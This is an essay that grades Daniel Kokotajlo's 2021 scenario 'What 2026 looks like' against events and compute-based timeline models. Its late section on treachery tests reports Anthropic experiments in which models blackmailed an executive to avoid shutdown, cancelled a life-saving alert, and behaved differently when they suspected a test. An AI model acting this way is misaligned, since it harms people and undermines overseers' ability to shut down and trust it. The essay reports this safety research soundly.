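# Language-model scenarios written in 2021 compared with the quantitative AI timeline models of the same years

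## What was being forecast in 2021, and in what two ways?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do and when. In 2020 and 2021 few people did it at length, and many of those who did worked at small research groups concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They mainly asked when AI would transform the economy, and several of them built numerical models to estimate the date. The best known of these models, Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors from 2020, put the date around 2050.

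Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, instead told the next five years of AI as a story. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), posted on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, has one chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. Many readers now call the scenario strikingly accurate, while most of the field thinks the 2050 forecast is too late.

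### Language models in mid-2021

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue a document that a user begins. In mid-2021 the reference point was GPT-3, which OpenAI had described a year earlier. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), that is over 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion.

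In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) tested what GPT-3 could do without further training for each task. They wrote an instruction into the prompt, usually added between 10 and 100 worked examples, and let the model continue the text. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score beat the best result from other researchers' models that were trained specifically for the task and, like GPT-3, answered from memory. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and write short news articles that human readers struggled to tell from real ones. It did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

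The same team trained eight versions, from 125 million parameters up to the full size, and found that performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly as the models grew. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several researchers at a workshop on such models expected the gains to continue at sizes far beyond GPT-3. So the idea that bigger models would be better was circulating, at least among specialists, six months before Kokotajlo posted his story.

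Commercial use of language models was small. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted just over 300 applications using the model, which together generated about 4.5 billion words a day. One summarised customer feedback, another searched news archives, and a third supplied dialogue for a character in a virtual-reality film. Chatbots were a minor product, used mostly outside the West. The day after Kokotajlo posted his scenario, he learned that China had about 10 million active chatbot users and a market of $420 million a year, and he added the figures to the text. ChatGPT, which made chatbots a mass product, came out almost sixteen months after the scenario.

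Later accounts sometimes make the AI of 2021 sound more primitive than it was. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that when the scenario appeared, only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI, and that a model could, with every trick applied, add single-digit numbers correctly a little more than half the time. The Chinese user figures contradict the first claim, and the arithmetic results of Brown and colleagues contradict the second. Such exaggeration makes any correct forecast in the scenario look more impressive.

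### The quantities that forecasters counted

Much of the debate about dates concerns how much computation goes into building a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying 3.1 by 2.7, for example, takes one FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

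By convention, the figure covers only the final training run and not earlier experiments, which can mislead. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI judges that OpenAI probably used more total computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over five years, that rate multiplies compute by 3,125, or about three and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The cost of training rose more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because a dollar bought more computation each year.

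Developers also learn to do more with the same number of operations. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It comes from better algorithms, data and training techniques, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains. If a result that took 10²⁴ FLOP one year takes half that the next, algorithmic progress has doubled efficiency. Effective compute combines algorithmic progress with growth in the number of FLOP used. A developer who uses ten times as many FLOP, with methods three times as efficient, has raised effective compute thirtyfold.

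Most timeline models use these quantities to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A cheap system that could do the work of most scientists and engineers would qualify, but a popular chatbot would not. Many authors write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Writers often use the two terms for the same event, although a machine could have this ability years before the economy changed.

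Forecasters usually give each possible year a probability, then quote the median, the year by which the total probability reaches one half. Someone who gives transformative AI a 15% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 has a median of 2050. An arrival before 2035 would count against this forecast without refuting it, because the forecaster gave that a 15% chance. People tend to hear the median as a prediction that it will happen in 2050.

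### A story written forward and a date computed from inputs

A scenario, or vignette, is a concrete story of the future in which each period builds on the one before. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, then wrote 2023, and so on. In the 2023 chapter, for example, training giant models uses a significant share of the world's output of AI chips. In 2024 the chip shortage eases because manufacturers have had time to build new factories.

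Each added chapter lowers the chance that the whole story is right, because that chance is the product of each chapter's probability given the earlier ones. If each of five chapters has an even chance given the earlier ones, the full story has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo agreed that a fully told story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and that its author is bound to get many things wrong. He said he developed the content by looking at existing technology and asking what the obvious next step would be. For example, a model that predicts text well can be retrained to converse, and a model that converses can be trained to write notes to itself while working out an answer.

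A scenario of this kind assigns no probabilities. The author picks one continuation at each step, and the reader cannot tell how much more likely the author thought it was than the next alternative.

A quantitative model instead starts from uncertain inputs and calculates a probability for each date. In models that count computation, the forecaster first estimates how much effective compute would be enough to train transformative AI, expressing the estimate as a probability distribution. The forecaster then uses trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to project how much effective compute the richest developer could afford in each future year. The probability that transformative AI arrives by a given year is the probability that this developer can afford the required compute by then.

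Suppose the compute required is equally likely to be 10²⁸, 10³¹ or 10³⁴ FLOP. The largest affordable run today is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every two years. It passes the three requirements after 4, 10 and 16 years, so the median is 10 years from now. If it grows tenfold every year instead, it passes them after 2, 5 and 8 years, and the median falls to 5. Real models replace the three guesses with a smooth curve and project each trend separately, but the logic is the same. Other models of the period did not use compute and relied on records of past economic growth or past research.

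The arithmetic in a quantitative timeline model is easy to inspect. A critic who thinks chip prices will fall faster can change that one number and read off the new date, which is impossible with a written scenario. But the date's accuracy depends on the inputs, and no one in 2021 could measure the most important one, the amount of compute that would be enough to build the AI being forecast.

### How the 2021 scenario came to be written

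The scenario grew out of a small project at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term development of AI. On 15 June 2021, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to meet online on 25 and 26 June to write plausible future histories of the world with a focus on AI. He organised the event with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, after a trial day some months earlier, and credited the idea to John Salvatier. His employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, supported the work.

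Participants were to write a draft, criticize the implausible parts of each other's drafts, then revise and repeat. The announcement gave a sample objection: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants did not need literary skill or even realistic views about the future, since the purpose was to write down the views they already had and improve them.

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (October 2021) describes the aims of the wider effort. The group wanted to check that abstract views about AI, especially stories of extinction and proposals for safety, had at least one believable concrete version. It also hoped to notice themes that recurred across stories. Writers were to revise their stories until complaints about realism died down. Because the group had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios, the collection's hit rate cannot show how well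 scenario writing works in general.

Kokotajlo's post appeared six weeks after the workshop. In the introduction he explained that writing out a concrete example can change how plausible a possibility seems to its author. Most serious discussion of the future was about abstractions, such as the growth rate of world output or the speed of an AI "takeoff", and he thought concrete stories were a neglected complement. He also objected that fiction writers usually start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events follow from earlier ones and aren't arranged to make a point. He thought the researcher Paul Christiano's stories of AI disaster had helped people but lacked dates and numbers.

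Kokotajlo called the story the most realistic trajectory he could manage at that level of detail. For a time it was also titled "Daniel's median future", which used the word "median" loosely, since whole histories can't be put in order the way dates can. He thanked a number of people at AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk and elsewhere for conversations and comments on drafts.

In the introduction, Kokotajlo says he had to make up a good deal and at numerous points kept something that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better. He fully expected the real world "to diverge quickly" from the story. He challenged anyone who later used the divergence as evidence against his judgment to produce a scenario they had written in 2021, and said he would "bow deeply in respect" if it was as detailed as his and more accurate.

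The condition is fair in that it compares similarly specific forecasts, since a vague forecast is easier to get right than a specific one. It also protects the author, because hardly anyone wrote such stories in 2021 and a critic cannot go back and write one. One reader did post a rival list of developments for 2022 to 2026 in the comments, after half an hour's work. The challenge does not cover numerical models, which had made a different kind of claim.

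Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story past 2026 to some final state, such as extinction or utopia, but he never finished the next chapter. Reviewing the post later, he said that his median forecast for AGI had been about 2029 when he wrote it, and that AI systems take over the world in his draft of the 2027 chapter. He thought readers who expected AGI to be decades away had found the published chapters reasonable without noticing where they led. He called the trends and models behind the story its skeleton. The scenario thus implied a date for AGI beyond 2026, though the published text never states one.

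### Many small claims against one large one

The two kinds of forecast are hard to compare because they predict different things. The 2021 scenario contains dozens of small claims about the near future, on subjects from chip exports to the board game Diplomacy, and most of them have by now turned out to be true or false. A typical timeline model makes one main claim about an event that may be decades away. By December 2026 AI had not changed the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can yet tell whether that claim is right.

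Transformative AI's absence so far is slight evidence for the more cautious models. If one model gave it a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 20%, its absence by then favours the first model by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. This evidence is too weak to distinguish a median of 2030 from one of 2050, so the case against 2050 has to rest on other evidence, chiefly how fast AI systems have improved.

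The scenario's claims are also hard to score. Some are vague; Kokotajlo told Collier that his predictions about chip supply were "insufficiently quantitative" for a firm judgment. Others are related, so a reader who counts the rise of chatbots, the excitement about them and the investment in them as three successes may be counting one insight three times. The claims vary greatly in difficulty, and an author can raise a simple percentage of correct claims by saying what everyone already expected.

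The two methods can be compared directly on the quantities they both forecast. A compute model contains near-term projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and the scenario gives figures for some of the same things, including the size of the largest training run in 2024.

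## How often was the 2021 scenario right about 2022 to 2024?

Most of Kokotajlo's claims about models and money for 2022 to 2024 were right, although some events came earlier or later than he predicted. He was less accurate about chips and public enthusiasm. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) graded 35 claims from the chapters on those years and marked 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Several of the most important claims could be graded differently, depending on how one reads them and which facts one compares them with.

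### Multimodal models and chatbots

In the 2022 chapter, GPT-3 is "finally obsolete". OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind each have a model of about GPT-3's size that learns from images and video as well as text. They fine-tune these models by training them further for narrower purposes, such as answering questions or holding a conversation. People pay for the resulting chatbots because they are fun, but intellectuals consider them shallow. Programmers write the first libraries for combining prompts.

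The scenario's fine-tuned chatbots arrived on time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the release of LangChain, a popular library for linking prompts together. The multimodal models were mostly late. DeepMind presented Flamingo, which handled images and video, in April 2022, but it had fewer than half as many parameters as GPT-3. Google's much larger PaLM and the first ChatGPT were trained only on text. GPT-4, which could take images as input, came out in March 2023, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra followed in December.

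Soon after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo wrote that a month earlier he had felt mildly bad about making chatbots so central to the story, but that ChatGPT's reception had persuaded him events were basically on trend. When a reader objected that GPT-3 wasn't yet obsolete, he replied that nobody had much reason to use the original version, since much of what people credited to it came from the newer GPT-3.5. But he admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better. His line that the models of 2022 would "make GPT-3 look like GPT-1" was too strong.

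He predicted that the largest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia passed that number in October 2021, two months after he posted, with the text model Megatron-Turing NLG. The forecast therefore looks too cautious, but parameter count turned out to be a poor guide to a model's scale. Epoch AI estimates that Megatron-Turing took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. PaLM, with almost the same number of parameters, took about three times as much, and GPT-4 about 24 times as much. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count, so outsiders can't check his forecast against the leading model of 2023.

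### What training cost and what it earned

In the scenario's 2023 chapter, the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up a significant fraction of Nvidia's output. Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo in 2026, credited him with getting the cost right and put it at more than $100 million for 2023. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced models, counting the share of a computing cluster's price that a training run uses up. It also gives a doubling time of eight months for the cost of the largest runs, so a claim that was a little high for early 2023 could be right a year later. Some leading models cost less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cost "a few $10M's to train".

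The scenario wrongly predicted that the largest models of 2023 would take a year to train. xAI later trained Grok 3, far larger than any 2023 model, in about four months. The prediction that training would use "a significant fraction" of the chip output of companies like Nvidia is harder to grade, because the phrase could mean 3% or 30%. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, and Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on about 57,000 of its own chips rather than Nvidia's.

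Kokotajlo then wrote: "Revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so." PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025* reports, citing OpenAI's chief financial officer, that the company's annualised revenue (its current income scaled to a full year) reached $2 billion in 2023. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $200 million, a plausible price for a very large training run, in about five weeks. The claim holds easily if it is about whether a leading company's revenue covers the price of one training run. The company did not necessarily make a profit, since the same revenue had to pay for staff, failed experiments and the computers that answer users. In early 2021, when about 300 applications used GPT-3, few people were predicting that revenue would cover even the price of a training run.

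### The pause in 2024

Kokotajlo forecast that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024. Companies would instead fine-tune their models, distil them (train a small model to imitate a large one) and play around with them. He estimated that the largest training run would use "something like" 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This was very close, judging by the models released that year. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it has no larger estimate for any model released in 2024. Its estimates are 3.8 × 10²⁵ for both Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 3.0 × 10²⁵ for xAI's Grok-2. Extending the trend would have given a higher figure. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, written before any known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, assumed fourfold growth a year and projected that the top models would pass that mark in 2024 or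 2025.

These figures are rough because Google and OpenAI don't disclose them. Epoch AI rates its estimates for Gemini and GPT-4o as low in precision, and other estimates for Gemini are as high as 9 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI finds that when it infers compute from a model's benchmark scores alone, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The evidence shows that Kokotajlo had the right order of magnitude, but the exact match with Gemini is partly a coincidence of rounding and guesswork.

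The result also depends on whether a training run is dated by when it took place or by when the model was released. The first model that Epoch AI places above 10²⁶ FLOP is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates its training compute at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one page and 4.6 × 10²⁶ on another. xAI finished building the cluster in September 2024 and completed the main stage of training by January 2025, so it probably spent most of that compute in 2024. Kokotajlo wrote about the compute spent on a run, not about release dates. Read literally, his figure was too low by a factor of seven to nine.

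The pause was also short. For a year after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, no company released a model trained with more compute. Then xAI released Grok 3, fourteen months after Gemini, trained with 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, seven times Gemini's total. Growth of fivefold a year would have produced about the same increase over those fourteen months, so Grok 3 was back on the trend.

Kokotajlo's account of what companies would do instead was half right. He wrote that they would play around with what they had rather than train new models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies did spend a great deal of compute on experiments with training recipes. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly run. But the companies also trained many new models. GPT-4o, Claude 3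 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Grok-2 all date from 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

### Notes-to-self and fading hype

Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about models that reason in writing. In his 2024 chapter, developers have models produce a "stream of consciousness" in which each step leaves notes for the next. Even with fine-tuning, this "doesn't work nearly as well as hoped", because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. Kokotajlo had foreseen the technique but was a few months late, since in his story letting models run for longer becomes the main route to progress in 2025. Spicer saw underestimates elsewhere too and called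 the scenario, if anything, "under-optimistic on capabilities". Kokotajlo's related claim holds up better. He wrote that developers could easily build a bureaucracy (several model calls working together) that did impressive things, but could not make it reliable on most tasks.

The chapter's forecast for public enthusiasm was less accurate. It said that hype would begin to fade because the hopes of 2022 and 2023 had not come true, and that growth would slow because chatbots had already captured most of the people who wanted them. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled to $6 billion in 2024 and passed $20 billion in 2025. Spicer listed this forecast as one of the two claims that seemed most wrong to him, but a reader replied that it was completely right. Both views are possible because the passage covers both hype and growth. Nobody agreed on a way to measure hype, and many commentators were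 disappointed with AI at some point in 2024. Growth has a clear measure, and it did not slow at the largest chatbot company.

### Chips and export controls

In the 2024 chapter, the chip shortage eases because new chip factories have opened, not because demand has fallen. Spicer thought this claim, too, was among the least accurate. Using Wikipedia, he found seven new factories that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none of the seven could make the most advanced kind.

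SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, gave a far higher count, listing 97 new high-volume fabs due to start operating between 2023 and 2025, including 48 in 2024. The list covers planned openings at every wafer size, so many of the fabs make cheap chips for cars and appliances. "Lots of new fabs" was therefore true of the industry as a whole but mostly untrue of the chips that AI companies wanted. Collier thought nearly all the relevant new fabs were late and the shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

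Kokotajlo was also wrong about why the general chip shortage of 2021 would ease. It eased because demand softened, which he had ruled out as the cause. SEMI reported that manufacturing capacity grew more slowly in 2023 because of the softer demand and because customers were working through their stocks. The shortage of AI chips did not ease at all.

Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that he had overestimated how fast companies could build fabs and how much AI would help them design chips. She suggested that people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long physical things take. He rejected this as a general explanation of his errors, pointing out that he had also written that self-driving cars would not arrive soon.

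Kokotajlo foresaw the trade conflict. His 2024 chapter has the United States and China in "a full-on chip battle", with export controls and tariffs. The American government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, counts the scenario's later date as one of its few errors. That is a little harsh, since the chapter describes 2024, when such a battle was well under way. But Kokotajlo left it out of the chapters for 2022 and 2023, so a reader would naturally assume it began in 2024.

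The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, had already forecast in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China within a year. It marked the forecast wrong in 2019, but the controls in 2022 showed that the direction was right.

### How Spicer graded the claims

Spicer works at Sage, a group that makes tools for forecasters. He went through the three chapters and listed whatever he could reasonably state as a prediction, leaving some entries as vague as the original: "The hype is building" became "In 2022, the hype is building". He then gave each claim two scores:

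- Correctness runs from 0 for unambiguously wrong, through 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, to 2 for unambiguously right.
- Difficulty runs from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. A 3 means speculative but on trend.

He spent about an hour on the grading, relying mostly on intuition and doing a quick search when he was especially unsure. He showed the first version to the forecaster Eli Lifland and changed several correctness scores afterwards, but Lifland did not review every claim carefully and does not endorse them all. Lifland was not really an outsider either, since about five weeks later he appeared as one of Kokotajlo's collaborators on *AI 2027*, the sequel to the scenario.

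The grades by chapter were as follows. The last column is the average correctness that they imply.

| Chapter | Claims | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Mean correctness (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The totals here differ from the published ones. Spicer reported 8 claims partly right and 6 wrong, but his rows add up to 9 and 7. A commenter noticed the error and concluded that the total must be 37. The original total of 35 was correct, because the rows contain 19 claims fully right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. Spicer also reported a mean correctness of 1.43, but his published grades add up to 47 points over 35 claims, or 1.34. The difference is small. Twenty-one claims fully right, 8 partly right and 6 wrong would produce his figure,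 so he may have calculated it from a different version of the scores.

The scenario's accuracy fell each year, as one would expect when each chapter builds on the one before. Part of the decline is probably due to the subject matter. Much of the 2024 chapter is about AI propaganda that mostly did not appear, and Spicer had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society.

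The three claims that impressed him most were that revenue would recoup training costs, that 2024 would bring nothing substantially bigger, and that the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo put the third claim in brackets and began it with "So", as a consequence of the second, so those two should count as one success. The two claims that seemed furthest off were that hype would fade and that the chip shortage would ease.

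To check Kokotajlo's figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Spicer first cited DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and made the figure look fourteen times too high. A reader pointed out the size of the gap and proposed Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as a better comparison. Spicer agreed and changed his spreadsheet. Neither model was the largest training run of the year. Kokotajlo's figure is far too high compared with V3, close to Grok-2, very close to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and too low compared with Grok 3.

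Another grader might have drawn up a different list of predictions. Spicer had o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, extract predictions from the same text. It found two that he had missed, including Kokotajlo's bet that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30% a year, but it overlooked several of his. On the 2022 and 2023 claims, the model's correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 2. The model had no access to the web, so the gap exaggerates how far two careful people would disagree. Agreement was better in an earlier trial, Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, where a model's correctness scores matched those of human graders on 7 of 10 predictions.

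### What counts as a good score

Spicer took his scales from Arb Research, a consultancy that studied the forecasts of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, asked for the study and describes how it worked in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb collected about a third of the three men's nonfiction, pulled out hundreds of predictions and paid contractors to help score them. Karnofsky chose writers known for their stories so that the sample would not consist of people famous for having been right. The work took about eight weeks.

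Spicer reports that Asimov's mean correctness in that study was 0.82, well below Kokotajlo's 1.34. He called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. Kokotajlo's claims reached from five months to about three and a half years ahead.

The gap between Kokotajlo and Asimov also depends on subject. Karnofsky leaves out ambiguous forecasts and calculates the share of the rest that were right. Kokotajlo scores 73%, with 19 right out of 26. Asimov scores 44% on all his forecasts of thirty years or more (23 right, 29 wrong), but 73% on those about what technology would be able to do (11 right, 4 wrong). Kokotajlo's 26 include claims about society, and he would probably do better on the technical ones alone. Still, 73% over three years seems less extraordinary given that Asimov, writing casually in the 1960s, reached the same rate on technology decades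 away.

Karnofsky found no clear benchmark for a good score, but he noticed that forecasters who make interesting claims often get 40 to 50% of them right. Two assessments of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions suggest that how far ahead a forecast looks matters a great deal. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. A forecast's difficulty also matters, though grading it after the event is problematic.

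The State of AI Report is a closer comparison in subject and time. Each edition ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which the team grades in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, which is a score of 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Kokotajlo's claims score 67% by the same rule, although most were made further ahead. The 27 forecasts in the 2021 to 2023 editions, which cover roughly the same years as his three chapters, also score 57%.

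Some of Kokotajlo's claims were easier to satisfy than the State of AI team's. The team names an event, a threshold and a deadline, and never edits the wording afterwards, while Kokotajlo's list includes items, such as growing hype, that hardly any outcome could have contradicted. However, an independent grader scored his claims, while the State of AI team grades its own. Both did poorly on chips. The team's hardware forecasts scored only 44%, partly because it predicted semiconductor mergers that never closed.

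Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that the training runs of 2024 would be no bigger than those of 2023. In 2023 the State of AI team predicted, by contrast, that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and in 2024 they marked their prediction a miss.

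## How well does the 2021 scenario match 2025 and 2026?

Spicer's grades stop at 2024, and nobody appears to have published similar grades for the 2025 and 2026 chapters. Kokotajlo reviewed them in his 2026 interview with Collier. He said events had stayed closer to the story than even he had expected, and that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". Most of his technical forecasts for those years came true. He was wrong about how companies would train AI agents, and more seriously wrong about how AI would affect politics and the internet.

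### Longer thinking and bigger models

In the 2025 chapter, Kokotajlo wrote that making models bigger "is not what's cool anymore" and that developers would instead have models run for longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving an answer. This describes 2025 well. After OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and xAI released models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers also built agent frameworks, in which one model hands work to others and another checks the result. Kokotajlo made this forecast almost six months before the paper that made chain-of-thought prompting widely known.

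Kokotajlo was less clearly right about model size. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, two of the largest models at the time, came out in February 2025. Grok 4, still the largest run on Epoch AI's list, followed in July. After that, the largest runs seem to have stopped growing for a while. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives a best guess that no leading company had made a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, although total computing power was growing about as fast as the group had forecast. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, so this is partly a judgment on his own work. The group also says its uncertainty is extremely wide because companies keep their training compute secret.

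Two smaller claims in the same passage are harder to judge. Kokotajlo wrote that models would already have trillions of parameters, but most leading companies don't publish the number. He also wrote that experts would be working out how to train bureaucracies to cope with unfamiliar tasks and to keep learning while in use. This forecast was about what people would try, so it was hard to get wrong. When he spoke to Collier, he still described very large bureaucracies and this kind of continuous learning as future changes.

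### Diplomacy, video games and how agents learned

The 2025 chapter opens with AIs that play Diplomacy as well as human experts. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and may break their promises, so a program has to talk convincingly as well as plan. In the story, developers build a large pretrained model into a bigger system and improve the whole system by reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times and training favours whatever scored well. A million gamers visit the website to play with it. In 2026 developers apply the same method to many video games, and this work leads to assistants that can do useful jobs.

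The milestone came in November 2022, three years earlier than the scenario predicted, when Meta presented Cicero. The system paired a language model with a separate planning program. Over 40 games in an anonymous online Diplomacy league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Astral Codex Ten lists the date as one of the scenario's few errors.

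Kokotajlo told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it was as good as the humans only when they did not know that one player was an AI. As he remembered it, Meta kept the program anonymous because tests suggested that people who knew could talk it into giving up all its resources. In an earlier comment on his own post, he wrote that Diplomacy fell sooner than he expected but in a way that generalised less. The weaker generalisation matters more than the date, because in the scenario the Diplomacy system is the breakthrough that makes assistants possible, and Cicero did not lead to anything similar.

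The companies trained their agents on coding problems, mathematics and web research instead. Computers can check many of the answers automatically, and customers pay for these skills. Kokotajlo said that he had thought too simply about the game-playing programs of the 2010s and the language models of the 2020s, picturing developers literally combining the two lines of research, and he called the result "totally wrong".

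However, he correctly predicted that developers would turn pretrained language models into agents by reinforcement learning on many tasks. He was wrong about which tasks, so the prediction was about half right.

The scenario was also wrong about video games as a product. In the 2026 chapter, people download a companion that plays games with them and chats intelligently about the game, and every month a new version can play more games. Kokotajlo told Collier that no large company built its business on this because most games are visual and many run in real time, so a model would have to process an enormous stream of images, which is very expensive and would add little revenue. He said he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side. A year earlier, in the comments on *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a reader asked what he would change about the chapters for 2025 and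 2026, and he said he would put less emphasis on video games.

Kokotajlo remembers the 2025 chapter as predicting a little more than it did. He told Collier that he had predicted good agents for 2025, able to use a computer, browse the internet on their own, and run for long periods. The chapter has no agents like that. In the 2022 chapter, people dream about an assistant that browses the internet to buy a USB stick, and assistants start to do serious work only in 2026.

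### Tests that tempt models into treachery

Kokotajlo made an oddly specific prediction about 2025. He wrote that safety researchers would test whether AIs would turn treacherous in contrived situations where they could seemingly profit from it. Some AIs would press "kill all humans" buttons or lie about how dangerous a proposed AI design was. The press would run sensational stories, but few people would be shocked, because in other contrived situations the same AIs would refuse to press the button or explain that Islam is true. The answers would be confusing and would support almost any conclusion.

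Researchers ran many experiments like this in 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. In one setup, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. In a more extreme setup, the executive is trapped in a server room with falling oxygen, and many models cancelled the alert that would have saved him. Newspapers covered the blackmail widely.

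The results were also hard to interpret, as he had predicted. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. Some readers concluded that the models were dangerous, and others that Anthropic had built a scenario in which blackmail was the only interesting outcome.

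Kokotajlo told Collier that the line about Islam was his control. If a researcher can get an AI to say anything, getting it to press a terrible button shows very little. He had briefly tried the control on ChatGPT and, after a lot of coaxing, mostly succeeded in getting it to say that Islam is true.

The comparison suggests he was too dismissive in 2021, when he wrote that AI behaviour would be "whimsical bullshit", with evidence available for any view. In Anthropic's experiments, models from competing companies resorted to blackmail at similarly high rates without being asked to, which is more systematic than the behaviour in his story. He clearly succeeded in forecasting the experiments and the argument about them, but was less accurate about what they would find.

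Kokotajlo also predicted that at least one popular LessWrong post, with a score above 100, would turn out to have been written mostly by an AI. This did not come true, and neither he nor Collier could remember such a case as of early 2026.

### Whether the AIs had useful ideas

In a passage about AI safety research, Kokotajlo wrote that the AIs of 2025 would not be smart enough to produce "any particularly helpful new ideas", and he went on to describe a single good idea about alignment that was probably luck. If the forecast applies only to safety research, it may well have been right for 2025.

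If the claim was about AI in general, it was too pessimistic. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly propose and improve computer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so only AlphaEvolve's result was a new discovery, and it was a modest one.

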